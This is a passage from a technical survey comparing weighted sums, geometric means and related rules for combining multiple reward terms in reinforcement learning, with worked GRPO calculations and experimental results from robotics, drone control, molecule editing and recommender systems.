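All these methods eventually turn several terms into one number, and researchers disagree about whether a learner should receive only that number. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence. They said that a single number could represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for several objectives solved special cases.

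Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can't reach some good compromises, such as Y above. They add that some preferences have no numerical form, such as a lexicographic preference under which any improvement in correctness outweighs any change in brevity. They also reject the claim about generality, since a method for any number of rewards can handle one reward, but the reverse isn't true.

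The argument about compromises is correct for weighted sums but not for all single-number rewards, since the geometric mean is one number and it selects Y. Lexicographic preferences are also less of a problem in practice than in theory. If a grader records correctness and brevity to two decimal places, a weighted sum ranks answers lexicographically when correctness has more than 100 times the weight of brevity.

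Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a non-linear rule can address the problem, but object that something outside the agent must keep track of the totals and that the agent gets no reward until the end of the episode. The method of Kim, Suh and colleagues largely answers this objection by giving a reward at every step. However, the agent needs a larger state, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that expanding the state can change how the optimisation behaves. The objection hardly applies to a language model that gets one reward per finished answer.

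Other preferences can't be expressed by any single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that most multi-objective tasks can't be expressed by a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. Adding past rewards to the state removes this obstacle for ESR but not for SER. Suppose a designer prefers a half-and-half mixture of X and Z to either alone. Whatever fixed rewards X and Z get, the mixture's expected reward is halfway between them, so it can't be higher than both. Only a reward that depends on what the policy does in other episodes could express this preference.

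Vamplew and colleagues' other main argument is that a learner given only the combined reward has to learn again from new rewards if people's priorities shift, while one given the separate terms can estimate the value of its actions under many different weights. Combining the terms by geometric mean doesn't avoid this problem. In the GRPO example, the long, nearly correct answer C and the mostly wrong answer D had the same geometric mean, so a designer who later cared less about brevity couldn't tell from the reward alone which answer to prefer.

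## Learning from a reward that is often zero

A system can learn to prefer better answers only if it sometimes produces them. Early in training, a rule that gives zero reward to any answer with a failed term may give zero to nearly every answer. The system then has almost nothing to learn from, even if the rule would rank better answers correctly.

If every term is positive, the derivative of the geometric mean G with respect to term r_j is

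∂G/∂r_j = w_j G / r_j.

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models that redesign drug molecules, gives the equal-weight version of this formula. Under a weighted sum, the derivative is always w_j.

Dividing by r_j directs effort to the lowest term. The exchange rate between two terms, worked out earlier, is the ratio of their derivatives.

Because of the factor G, the gain from improving one term depends on the others. Suppose one of five equally weighted terms is at 0.01. If the other four are at 1, the derivative for the low term is about 8. If they are also at 0.01, it is 0.2, or 40 times smaller. The geometric mean therefore rewards progress least on answers that are bad at everything. If another term is exactly zero, raising r_j leaves the reward at zero.

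GRPO and other policy-gradient methods never compute this derivative. The grader may be a program that runs tests, which has no derivative to compute. These methods instead sample answers and average

(advantage of the answer) × (gradient of the logarithm of the answer's probability).

In the GRPO objective that Liu and colleagues give, the reward appears only inside the advantage. The slope of G matters only if answers in the group have different scores on r_j, since it affects how far apart their rewards are. G is extremely steep just above r_j = 0, but this doesn't help if every sampled answer scores zero on r_j.

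### Five yes-or-no terms

If every term is either 0 or 1, the geometric mean is 1 when all the terms are 1 and 0 otherwise. The weights then make no difference, and the plain product and the minimum give the same rewards.

Suppose a model's answers meet each of five such terms 30% of the time, independently. The chance of a joint success is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or 0.24%. The chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one is

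1 − (1 − 0.00243)⁸ ≈ 0.019.

In the other 98.1% of groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Under an equal-weight sum, only about one group in 2,700 would have eight identical totals.

| Chance of meeting each term | Joint success | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 70% | 17% | 77% |
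| 90% | 59% | 99.9% |

The difficulty is therefore mostly at the start. Sampling more answers helps slowly. At 30% per term, a group needs about 285 answers to have an even chance of containing a success. This assumes that the terms are independent. Joint successes could be as common as 30% if the same answers tend to meet all five terms, but rarer than 0.24%, or impossible, if the terms conflict.

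An uninformative group at least does no harm, unlike a sum that rewards brevity when every answer is wrong.

### What standardisation does to a rare success

When a group of eight does contain one answer with a non-zero reward R, the mean is R/8 and the standard deviation is R√7/8. That answer's advantage is

(R − R/8) / (R√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65,

and each of the others gets −0.38. (With the sample standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues use, the figures are 2.47 and −0.35.) R cancels, so a reward of 0.02 has the same effect as a reward of 1. Rarer successes also get larger advantages. Two equal successes in eight get 1.73 each, while one in 64 gets 7.9.

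This is useful with yes-or-no terms, because a rare answer that meets every term should be strongly reinforced. But the failed answers all get the same advantage, so an answer that met four terms is discouraged as much as one that met none.

With graded scores, the least correct answer can get the highest value. Suppose seven answers score 0.9 on correctness and 0 on brevity, and the eighth scores 0.02 on both. Only the eighth has a non-zero geometric mean, 0.02, so it gets +2.65 and the seven nearly correct answers each get −0.38.

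Many implementations, including that of Gao and colleagues, add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens the effect for very small rewards. With a constant of 0.0001, a lone reward of 0.01 still gets an advantage of 2.57, but a reward of 0.001 gets 2.03 and a reward of 0.0001 gets 0.66.

Leaving out the division makes the advantage 0.875R, so a tiny reward has a tiny effect. Liu and colleagues tried this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call external tools, with a reward that summed two terms. Across five runs, correctness improved about as much as with their own method, but the model failed to learn the required output format. This is a reason for caution, although they didn't test a product of terms.

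Standardising each term separately before combining them would avoid most of the empty groups. In the example of five terms, any one term varies within about 94% of groups of eight. But standardised scores can be negative, so a geometric mean can't combine them. Gao and colleagues use a smooth minimum instead,

−log(exp(−A₁) + exp(−A₂) + … + exp(−A_K)),

where A_k is the answer's standardised score on term k. On their main test, this version succeeded about as often as their geometric mean (47.0% against 48.9%).

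### Partial scores and floors

The most direct remedy is to replace yes-or-no terms with scores that rise gradually. Gao and colleagues want each deficient property of a molecule to improve by at least a set margin. They score this with a logistic curve that equals 0.5 at the target and has a steepness inversely proportional to the margin. If the steepness is 5 divided by the margin, an unchanged molecule scores 0.007 and one halfway to the target scores 0.076, so the second gets more reward even though neither counts as a success. Adding these curves to the geometric mean raised the success rate from 39.7% to 48.9%, but both versions used graded scores, so this doesn't measure the gain over yes-or-no terms.

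A graded score can still be practically zero where the system starts. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move the hand on its arm to a given position and orientation. The hand's reward is a position score multiplied by an orientation score, each of the form exp(−error/width). Targets can be 2.5 metres away. If the position score had a width of 5 centimetres, an error of 2.5 metres would score about 2 × 10⁻²², giving the robot no indication of where to walk. With a width of 1 metre, the same error would score 0.08, but errors of 10 and 2 centimetres would score 0.90 and 0.98, giving the robot little incentive to be precise.

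Their solution is to make the width depend on the error, with narrower widths as the hand gets closer. This makes the reward drop suddenly at each change of width. For example, if the width changes from 1 metre to 0.25 metres at an error of 0.5 metres, the score falls from 0.61 to 0.14 as the hand crosses that distance, and doesn't return to 0.61 until the error is down to 0.125 metres. A robot that maximised only near-term reward would stop just outside the boundary. The trained robot reached average errors of 3.2 centimetres and 6.8 degrees, so drops of this kind didn't prevent it from learning.

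The product also includes a score for how close the robot's body is to the target. This score reaches its maximum of 1 at a set distance, so that the robot doesn't walk right on top of the target. According to the paper, it guides the robot from far away, where the hand's score is uniformly small. But the derivative of the product with respect to the body's score is the hand's score. If that were 10⁻²², walking closer would barely increase the product, so the body's score is useful only with the adaptive widths.

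Any partial score requires someone to decide how much partial success is worth. Half of a proof may be worth nothing, and a model can learn to collect partial credit without ever finishing.

A floor makes a yes-or-no term informative without a new grader, but it again lets the terms an answer meets compensate for those it misses. With five equally weighted terms and a floor of 0.01, answers that meet five, four, three, two, one and no terms get rewards of 1, 0.40, 0.16, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If all the yes-or-no terms have the same floor, the geometric mean ranks answers by the total weight of the terms they meet, as the weighted sum does. Only the spacing between rewards differs, and meeting the last remaining term raises the reward more than it would under the sum.

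### Starting with a sum

A designer can use a sum until joint successes become common and then change to a product. One way to do this is to blend the two in a reward of (1 − t)S + tG, where S is the weighted sum, G is the weighted geometric mean, and t rises from 0 to 1. With yes-or-no terms and GRPO, the change isn't gradual for a group without a joint success, which trains the model just as a pure sum would until t reaches 1. G is zero for every answer in such a group, so the rewards are (1 − t)S, and standardisation cancels the factor 1 − t.

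Lowering the exponent p of a power mean from 1 to 0 changes the advantages more smoothly. An answer that meets k of five equally weighted terms gets a reward of (k/5)^(1/p), so meeting two terms gives 0.40 at p = 1, 0.16 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.25. As p falls, more of the positive advantage goes to whichever answer meets the most terms.

A model trained first on the sum may learn to neglect a hard term before training switches to the product. Suppose the sum raises four easy terms to 95% while the fifth falls from 30% to 1%. If the terms are still independent, joint success is 0.81%, more than three times its starting rate. Training on the sum lowers joint success only if the fifth term falls below about 0.3%. That can happen when terms conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiments with summed rewards, correctness collapsed completely, so a later switch to a product would have had no successes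 to reinforce.

### Adding terms one at a time

Another schedule starts with one term and adds another each time the model reliably meets the latest one. In the example, suppose the model reaches 90% success on each term before the next is added, and success on terms not yet added stays at 30%. Joint success on the included terms is then 30% with one term, 27% with two and 20% with all five. At every stage, more than 80% of groups contain a success, compared with 1.9% when training starts with all five terms.

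Assuming that the waiting terms stay at 30% is optimistic, because training on brevity alone may make correct answers rarer. If it does, the order in which the terms are introduced matters. Raising a term's weight gradually from zero also doesn't introduce the term gradually in a product if its score can be zero, because a zero score makes the whole product zero at any positive weight.

Reward terms are often introduced gradually in robotics, though they are summed rather than multiplied. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes training in which all the penalty coefficients rise linearly from zero, which makes the outcome less sensitive to their exact final values. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a second learner adjusts the weights of the auxiliary rewards as the robot improves. In tests of driving through confined spaces and over rough ground, this worked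 better than rewards designed by experts. Both results support changing the reward during training, but neither concerns switching from a sum to a product.

### Rewarding the logarithm

Using log G as the reward removes the factor G from the derivative, leaving w_j/r_j. Raising a low term then increases the reward by the same amount whether the other terms are good or bad. With five equally weighted terms, doubling one of them from 0.01 always adds 0.14 to log G. It adds 0.059 to G if the other terms are perfect, but only 0.0015 if they are also at 0.01.

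Under GRPO this benefit is smaller than it looks, since standardisation already enlarges small differences in a group where every answer is bad. The logarithm matters more when the group is mixed:

| G | Advantage with reward G | Advantage with reward log G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −0.93 | −1.52 |
| 0.001 | −0.93 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.84 |
| 0.9 | +1.46 | +0.95 |

The logarithm separates the two bad answers, which score alike under G, but barely separates the decent answer from the very good one, so it suits the beginning of training better than the end. A term at exactly zero also makes the logarithm negative infinity, so the designer needs a floor, and the choice of floor sets the penalty for failure.

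The log-probability reward of Wang and colleagues is an experiment of this type, but their comparison with a weighted sum doesn't separate the effect of the logarithm from the effect of multiplying.

If scores can't exceed 1, log G is never positive. This is harmless for a language model that gets one reward per answer, because standardising the rewards removes any constant added to all of them. But a robot that gets a reward at every step, and whose episode ends when it falls, may learn to fall early to avoid further negative rewards.

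### Positive rewards for walking robots

Designers of walking robots typically reward the robot for following a speed command and penalise it for things such as jerky movements, slipping feet and high joint torques. If a robot earns 3 per time step for the task and loses 5 in penalties, adding the terms gives −2 per step. At 100 steps per second, walking for five seconds gives a total of −1,000 and falling after a tenth of a second gives −20, so the robot does better by falling.

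Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, avoided this with the reward

r_pos × exp(0.2 × r_neg),

where r_pos is the sum of the positive terms and r_neg is the sum of the penalties, which are negative. The robot in the example now gets 3 × exp(−1) = 1.10 per step, so five seconds of walking earns 552 and an immediate fall earns 11. They also gave a separate reward of −10 when the body touched the ground. Their real robot ran at up to 3.75 metres per second on flat ground.

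Later in 2022, Margolis and Agrawal used the same form in *Walk These Ways*, with a coefficient of 0.02, to train one controller for many gaits. They worried that large penalties could make the robot abandon its task or end the episode early. In this form, the penalties only scale the task reward, so progress on the task always raises the total.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each penalty acts as a score between 0 and 1 that multiplies the task reward. As with a geometric mean, penalties matter little while the robot does the task badly and more as it improves, and the robot can't earn much by moving smoothly if its task reward is near zero.

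Terms within the same group can still compensate for one another, because the penalties trade off at fixed rates and r_pos is itself a sum. In the reward of Ji and colleagues, following the forward speed and following the turning speed are each worth up to 3. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still gets 3 × exp(−1) + 3 = 4.1 of the possible 6 from these two terms, since it earns the full 3 for not turning. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes the reward in a standard simulated walking task as a standing score times a speed score, where the standing score is a weighted combination of height and uprightness. A robot can't make up for lying down by moving fast, though greater height can partly offset being less upright.

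The coefficient in the exponential also determines whether the reward becomes sparse again. An untrained robot that flails can collect large penalties. If they total −50, a coefficient of 0.2 multiplies the task reward by 0.00005, while a coefficient of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.37.

*Shape Your Body* (2026) instead adds the terms and replaces a negative total with zero, which keeps most of the reward from going negative. With a task reward of 3, penalties of 5 and 10 then both give zero, so the robot has no incentive to reduce its penalty from 10 to 5. The exponential form with a coefficient of 0.2 gives 1.10 and 0.41 for the same penalties. To lessen the problem, the method introduces the penalties gradually during training and, outside the clipped sum, adds a small bonus for staying alive.

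*ExtremControl* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to copy a person's movements, uses the exponential of the weighted sum of all its terms as the reward. The terms are all negative, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. At any single step, this reward ranks outcomes in the same order as the weighted sum. Over several steps, it favours uneven performance. Two steps with sums of −1 give a total reward of 0.74, while one step at 0 and one at −2 give 1.14. Making the reward positive therefore does not by itself prevent the policy from neglecting a term.

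The reward's sign also matters when a safety rule multiplies it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues multiply each step's reward by 1 − δ, where δ rises from 0 to as much as 1 with the severity of the worst safety violation, and they reduce future rewards in the same way. If penalties have brought a step's reward down to −1, a violation with δ = 0.5 raises it to −0.5, and the worst possible violation raises it to zero. The researchers therefore rewrote their penalties on power use, jerky actions and instability as bounded rewards that are never negative. A reward of 0.6 then falls to 0.3 or zero for the same violations.

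## Measured comparisons with weighted sums

Whether an agent is trained on a sum or a geometric mean, it usually does best when judged by the same rule. A comparison is therefore most informative when both rules use the same reward terms and the results are judged by a separate measure, such as the share of outputs that meet every requirement. Few experiments do this. Most change the terms or their scaling along with the rule, and few tune the weights of the sum as carefully as Wang and colleagues did for their helpfulness and harmlessness rewards.

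### A controller for a racing drone

In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to control a four-rotor racing drone. The network receives the rotation rates the pilot wants and sets each motor's power about 730 times a second. The researchers multiplied the reward terms, and believed they were the first in reinforcement learning to do so as a deliberate design choice.

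An earlier controller from the same group, Neuroflight, learned from a weighted sum of five terms, with coefficients of 1 for reducing the tracking error, 100 for avoiding abrupt motor changes, 1,000 for low power use while on target, and a billion for avoiding idle or overdriven motors. Only one of dozens of trained agents was controllable on the real drone, and its motors oscillated rapidly and overheated. Mysore and colleagues blamed the reward, whose terms conflicted and had very different scales. Small changes to the simulator or the network made training fail. They also wanted the reward to act like a logical AND, so that an agent couldn't ignore any objective.

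Their own reward has three terms between 0 and 1. Tracking falls from 1 when there is no error to 0 at an error of 300 degrees per second. Smoothness is 1 minus the change in a motor's command since the previous step. Thrust is 1 minus the distance of a motor's command from 34% power, which was enough for hovering. The last two terms are themselves geometric means over the four motors. The reward is

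R = (tracking × smoothness × thrust)^(1/3).

The researchers also add a small constant to each score so that one zero doesn't hide differences in the other terms, and they cap the result at 1.

Nesting one geometric mean inside another makes the reward fairly insensitive to a fault in a single motor, because each motor's smoothness has a weight of only 1/12. If one motor's command jumps by half its range and everything else is perfect, R falls to 0.5^(1/12) ≈ 0.94. If all four motors' commands jump by that much, R falls to 0.79.

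The next table compares the new agents with the one usable Neuroflight agent and a tuned PID controller, the conventional feedback method for drones. Errors are in degrees per second.

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error in flight | Current in flight (amps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| New agents | 6.75 ± 2.13 | 4.20 ± 1.14 | 5.86 ± 3.10 |

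All the new agents could fly the drone. Their motor signals were smoother, and training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

These results support the whole design, but they don't show how much multiplication contributed. The new agents also received more information, including the previous motor commands, and an agent can hardly learn to avoid abrupt changes without those. They trained on targets that varied continuously, as a pilot's commands do, while Neuroflight's target changed once and then returned to zero.

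Even with the geometric mean, some agents followed commands to turn left or right (yaw) very accurately at the expense of roll and pitch. All three rotations shared one tracking term, so the geometric mean didn't penalise this trade-off as it would have if each rotation had had its own term.

### Sums and products on four benchmarks

Mysore and colleagues also compared the two rules on four standard simulated tasks. In Half Cheetah and Ant, a robot runs forward, and in Acrobot and Pendulum, the agent has to swing an arm upright. They used three common algorithms, DDPG, PPO and SAC, with several random seeds for each, and scored every agent by both rules. Higher scores are better throughout.

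| Task and algorithm | Trained on sum, judged by sum | Trained on product, judged by sum | Trained on sum, judged by product | Trained on product, judged by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, DDPG | 2,273 | 1,659 | 656 | 696 |
| Half Cheetah, PPO | 1,875 | 1,435 | 602 | 644 |
| Half Cheetah, SAC | 949 | 1,260 | 234 | 606 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,687 | 1,543 | 766 | 785 |
| Ant, PPO | 362 | 198 | 303 | 563 |
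| Ant, SAC | 1,300 | −138 | 743 | 197 |
| Acrobot, DDPG | 463 | 649 | 36 | 154 |
| Acrobot, PPO | 462 | 514 | 22 | 101 |
| Acrobot, SAC | 513 | 736 | 31 | 180 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 298 | 349 | 69 | 100 |
| Pendulum, PPO | 287 | 312 | 76 | 76 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 416 | 405 | 120 | 116 |

Agents trained on the product scored higher on the product than agents trained on the sum in 9 of the 12 cases, and higher even on the sum in 6. On Half Cheetah, agents trained on the sum with DDPG and PPO earned more reward by running faster while using more power and pushing more joints to their limits. On Pendulum, some agents trained on the sum ignored the penalties on speed and effort, while those trained on the product always satisfied them.

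Acrobot is the cleanest comparison because both rules used the same normalised terms without tuned weights. On the other tasks, the sum kept its original hand-tuned weights while the product used newly normalised terms. All three algorithms did better on Acrobot when trained with the product, even when scored by the sum. The agents trained on the sum had got stuck in poor local optima, which the product helped the others avoid. A better goal can't explain the result, because no agent can score higher on the sum than the best possible agent for the sum.

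The clearest result against multiplying reward terms is that SAC failed on Ant with the product reward. SAC also failed when trained on the normalised progress term alone, so the researchers attributed the failure to how that term was scaled, not to multiplication. But switching to a product requires normalising the terms in some way, so this is still a practical risk.

Mysore and colleagues conclude that multiplication isn't strictly better but gives more consistent results. With multiplication, scores varied less between seeds in 19 of 24 comparisons. The 24 comparisons come from 12 pairs of training conditions, each judged twice, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent comparisons would. Consistency also isn't always a benefit. For example, SAC's agents on Ant varied little because they all did badly. Mysore and colleagues also say that multiplication gave consistently better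 results with PPO, but its mean score was higher in only five of the eight PPO comparisons.

El Mabsout and Mancuso, who both worked on the drone, later generalised the rule to other power means in Fulfillment Priority Logic.

### Editing drug molecules

Gao and colleagues directly compared a geometric mean with a sum when training language models to edit molecules. The model receives a molecule written as text and instructions about three to five predicted properties, such as how easily the molecule enters the brain. A property that misses its target must improve by a set margin, and one that already meets its target must stay within that margin of its original value.

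The score for a property that should stay the same is the product of two logistic curves, one for each edge of the permitted range. If the steepness is 5 divided by the margin, as in the earlier example, an unchanged property scores 0.99, one at the edge of the range scores 0.5, and one that has moved by twice the margin scores 0.007.

Suppose two properties of a molecule need to improve and two need to stay the same. A model that returns the original molecule scores 0.007 on each of the first two and 0.99 on each of the others. An equal-weight sum gives this model a reward of 0.50, half of the maximum, while an equal-weight geometric mean gives it 0.08.

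The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on examples of the task. The next table shows how the rule and the logistic scores affected the results. An attempt succeeds if it improves every deficient property by its margin and keeps the others within theirs. Similarity measures how much of the original structure remains.

| Training | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
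| Fine-tuned model, no reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, sum | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean and logistic scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, sum | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum and logistic scores | 47.0% | 0.59 |

Training on a sum made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Replacing the sum with a geometric mean under GRPO raised the success rate by 15.5 percentage points, more than the 9.2 points from adding the logistic scores. The geometric mean also restored similarity, although the reward has no separate term for it. Keeping several properties close to their old values probably favours small edits.

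The comparison omits a sum of logistic scores. The properties have very different scales, which matters for a sum but not for a geometric mean, so a sum without the logistic scores is a weak baseline. The results for GDPO suggest that scale isn't the whole explanation, because GDPO standardises each term before adding but did even worse with the sum. However, each group contained only four molecules, which gives a noisy estimate of a term's standard deviation. The table also doesn't show the spread across repeated training runs, and the researchers don't report tuning the sum's weights.

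Gao and colleagues use a smooth minimum with GDPO, whose standardised scores can be negative. This gives the most weight to the lowest term, so scores of −1, 0 and 1 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. Their appendix describes this kind of rule as penalising only the weakest property, but that is true only of a much sharper version than the one they used.

Neither rule was clearly better once the logistic scores were added. For Mistral, the geometric mean was slightly ahead on the familiar combinations of properties in the table and led 39.5% to 38.3% on less familiar ones. For a Llama model, the smooth minimum led 43.4% to 40.3% on the familiar combinations but trailed 35.6% to 37.2% on the less familiar ones. Each figure comes from 2,500 test molecules, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of about one percentage point. The reinforcement learning data apparently included molecules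 for all ten combinations, so the less familiar set does not test the models on unseen tasks.

Some tasks were also much harder than the averages suggest. On two of the less familiar combinations, the geometric mean raised Mistral's success rate from 4.8% to 7.6% and from 1.4% to 3.4%. These are large relative gains, but the model still failed on more than 90% of molecules.

The model generated 20 candidates for each test molecule, and the evaluation counted a success if any of them succeeded. The success rates are therefore higher than the chance that a single candidate succeeds. The evaluation used the same property predictors as the reward, so it measures whether the candidates satisfied the predictors, not whether they would have the desired properties in a laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that the predictors may be inaccurate.

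### Choosing what shoppers see

*OneTrans-GSR* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender system that ByteDance uses for online shopping. For each request, a model chooses and orders a list of product cards, short videos, livestreams and advertisements. The previous system generated several lists and used a second model to select one. The new system generates lists with a single model, which learns from a reward model during training but doesn't need it when serving users.

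The reward has four terms: clicks, orders, the value of goods sold, and an estimate of repeat purchases within 14 days. In training, the model samples 32 lists for each request. The algorithm min-max scales each term within these 32, raises any scaled score below 0.0001 to that floor, and takes the geometric mean of the four scores with tuned weights. It then standardises the result. The algorithm separately standardises a reward for softer business preferences, such as showing a variety of content, and adds a tenth of it to the advantage.

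As in the earlier min-max example, a list that is only slightly worse than the others on one term can lose most of its reward, though the floor keeps the reward above zero.

Cheng and colleagues compared this reward with GRPO, GDPO and HERO, which combines sparse and dense rewards. All four used the same list-generating model, reward models and number of samples. The table gives each method's relative gain in the reward models' scores over the lists the previous system showed, with the standard deviation over three days.

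| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.068 ± 0.003 | 0.012 ± 0.005 | −0.040 ± 0.006 |
| Geometric mean | 0.077 ± 0.028 | 0.313 ± 0.058 | 0.287 ± 0.059 |
| GRPO | 0.075 ± 0.026 | 0.261 ± 0.035 | 0.206 ± 0.062 |
| GDPO | 0.149 ± 0.011 | 0.252 ± 0.075 | 0.105 ± 0.105 |
| HERO | 0.077 ± 0.028 | 0.249 ± 0.055 | 0.131 ± 0.091 |

The geometric mean scored highest on orders and sales value, and GDPO scored highest on clicks. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, GDPO raised the click score by 0.081 and the sales score by 0.145, while the geometric mean raised them by 0.009 and 0.327. Clicks are much more common than purchases, so one might expect a sum of standardised terms to improve them most easily, as it did here.

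The geometric mean had the highest average of the three gains over the previous system, at 0.226, compared with 0.181 for GRPO and 0.168 for GDPO. But its gains were not the most balanced, since its smallest was 0.077, on clicks, while GDPO's smallest was 0.105, on sales value. A higher average and a lower minimum than GDPO is the reverse of what the geometric mean's usual justification would suggest. This is possible because the geometric mean balanced scaled scores within each group of 32 lists, not gains over the previous system.

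The gap between the geometric mean and GRPO is 0.052 on orders and 0.081 on sales value, not much larger than the variation between days. Cheng and colleagues say that, given this variation, the results don't establish a statistically significant ranking. They tuned the weights of the geometric mean but don't give the formula or weights the GRPO baseline used to combine the terms, so the comparison doesn't show how a well-tuned weighted sum would perform.

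During generation, the system blocks any item that would break a mandatory limit, rather than relying on the geometric mean to enforce it. For milder rules, it lowers an item's chance of selection. In one variant, these controls replaced the reward for business preferences and reduced violations of the content-type rules from 3.08% to 0.11%. The gain in sales value fell slightly, from 0.287 to 0.266. A direct check during generation can therefore enforce a known rule better than a veto in the reward, because the check doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

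### The live test and the reward models

A week-long randomised test compared the complete new system with the previous one. Sales value per user rose by 2.63%, value to advertisers by 2.06% and repeat purchases by 2.03%, all statistically significant, and the system responded 13% faster. This is good evidence that the new system worked better, but not that the geometric mean was responsible, because the test did not include an otherwise identical model trained on a sum.

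The same test included a version trained with only one reward model. The main version used three, which the researchers trained from different starting points on different parts of the data. Its score for clicks, orders and sales value was the average of the three predictions minus 0.01 times their standard deviation, so lists on which the models disagreed got slightly lower scores.

| Reward models | Estimated gain in sales value | Live gain in sales value per user |
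|---|---|---|
| One | 33.7% | 1.41% |
| Three | 28.7% | 2.63% |

The single reward model looked better offline but did worse with real users. The system probably learned to exploit errors in that model, which raised the model's estimates without a matching rise in sales. Cheng and colleagues consider this possible but point out that the offline and live measures are different. They also say that the test doesn't separate the effect of the penalty for disagreement from that of the averaging. The penalty probably mattered less, since its coefficient was 0.01.

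Both versions combined the terms by geometric mean, so the rule did not prevent this problem. The result also weakens the offline comparison with GRPO and GDPO. In the only offline ranking that the researchers checked with real users, the version that had led by 5 percentage points in estimated sales value did worse than the other. The geometric mean led GRPO by about 8 points on the same measure, but nobody tested that lead with real users.

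### Correlated terms in language models

By 2024, researchers were also considering the geometric mean for language models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* lists it among several ways to combine reward models, under the name Bernoulli-Nash. In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues combine the geometric mean with a method for handling correlations between terms. They object that GDPO gives every term the same scale but treats the terms as unrelated. If two graders measure nearly the same quality, a sum counts that quality twice. If two terms conflict, as correctness and brevity often do, answers differ mostly in how much of one they trade for the other.

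Gupta and colleagues first apply covariance sphering, which in its standard form transforms the scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If two standardised terms have a correlation of −0.9, most answers differ by being better on one term and worse on the other, and few are better on both. Sphering divides differences along this trade-off by √1.9, or 1.38, and multiplies differences where both terms rise or fall together by 1/√0.1, or 3.16, so the rare answers that improve both terms stand out more. It can also amplify noise. If the correlation is +0.9, sphering enlarges the small disagreements between two similar graders by the same factor of 3.16, even if those disagreements are only grading errors.

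The second step combines the transformed scores by Nash welfare or a soft minimum. Gupta and colleagues report that the method outperformed GDPO in mathematics and external tool use. In mathematics, its average accuracy was 1.5% higher and its token efficiency was 1.5 times as high. These figures are for the complete method, so they don't separate the effect of sphering from that of the aggregation rule.

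Sphered scores can be negative, so they have to be made positive before a geometric mean can combine them. Taking exponentials would bring back the ranking of a sum, as it does for error terms. *RVPO* (2026) uses this connection to place GDPO and stricter rules in one family. The power mean of the exponentials with exponent p near 0 corresponds to GDPO's ordinary average. A negative exponent −k gives the soft minimum

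−(1/k) × log(average of exp(−kZ_j) over the terms).

At k = 1, the soft minimum gives −0.43 to an answer with standardised scores of 1 and −1, and 0 to an answer with two scores of 0. GDPO would give both answers 0. For small k, the soft minimum is approximately the average score minus k/2 times the variance between the scores, so it penalises uneven scores.

### Interference between objectives

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether established alternatives to a fixed weighted sum stop a language model from neglecting an objective. They trained three models on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They use "cross-objective interference" to mean that training improves some objectives while others get worse.

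The comparison included a fixed weighted sum and several methods that change the weights during training. Dynamic weighting and the Lagrangian method change the weights on the rewards, while MGDA and GradNorm set the weights on the separate gradients. PAMA adapts the idea behind MGDA to language models. At any one step, these methods all add the terms or their gradients. Only Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from a target, is a non-linear function of the rewards themselves. Like the minimum, it doesn't let a high score on one term make up for the worst term. The comparison did not include a geometric mean.

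Every method showed interference on some models. GradNorm quickly lowered accuracy on one model while improving conciseness and clarity, and the fixed sum and dynamic weighting did the same on another. The Lagrangian method and PAMA sometimes kept accuracy high but barely improved the other objectives. Another model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, could improve on all three objectives. Tchebycheff scalarisation also showed interference, so a strict aggregation rule is evidently not enough to prevent it. These results don't show how a geometric mean would have performed.

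Lu and Jiang explain interference with a formula that applies to any aggregation rule. Suppose a small training step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηs) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, where s is the answer's combined reward and η is the step size. To a first approximation, an answer's probability changes by a factor of 1 + η(s − average s). The average of term r_m therefore changes by about

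η × Cov(r_m, s),

where Cov is the covariance over the model's answers. A term improves if answers with a high combined reward also tend to score highly on that term, and gets worse if they tend to score badly on it. The covariance can change sign as the model's answers change, so accuracy can rise early in training and fall later.

The group of four answers from the GRPO example shows how this works for a geometric mean. The next table gives each term's covariance with the standardised reward.

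| Rule | Weight on correctness | Covariance with correctness | Covariance with brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | +0.083 | +0.114 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | +0.016 | +0.148 |
| Weighted sum | 0.75 | +0.299 | −0.197 |
| Geometric mean | 0.75 | +0.266 | −0.147 |

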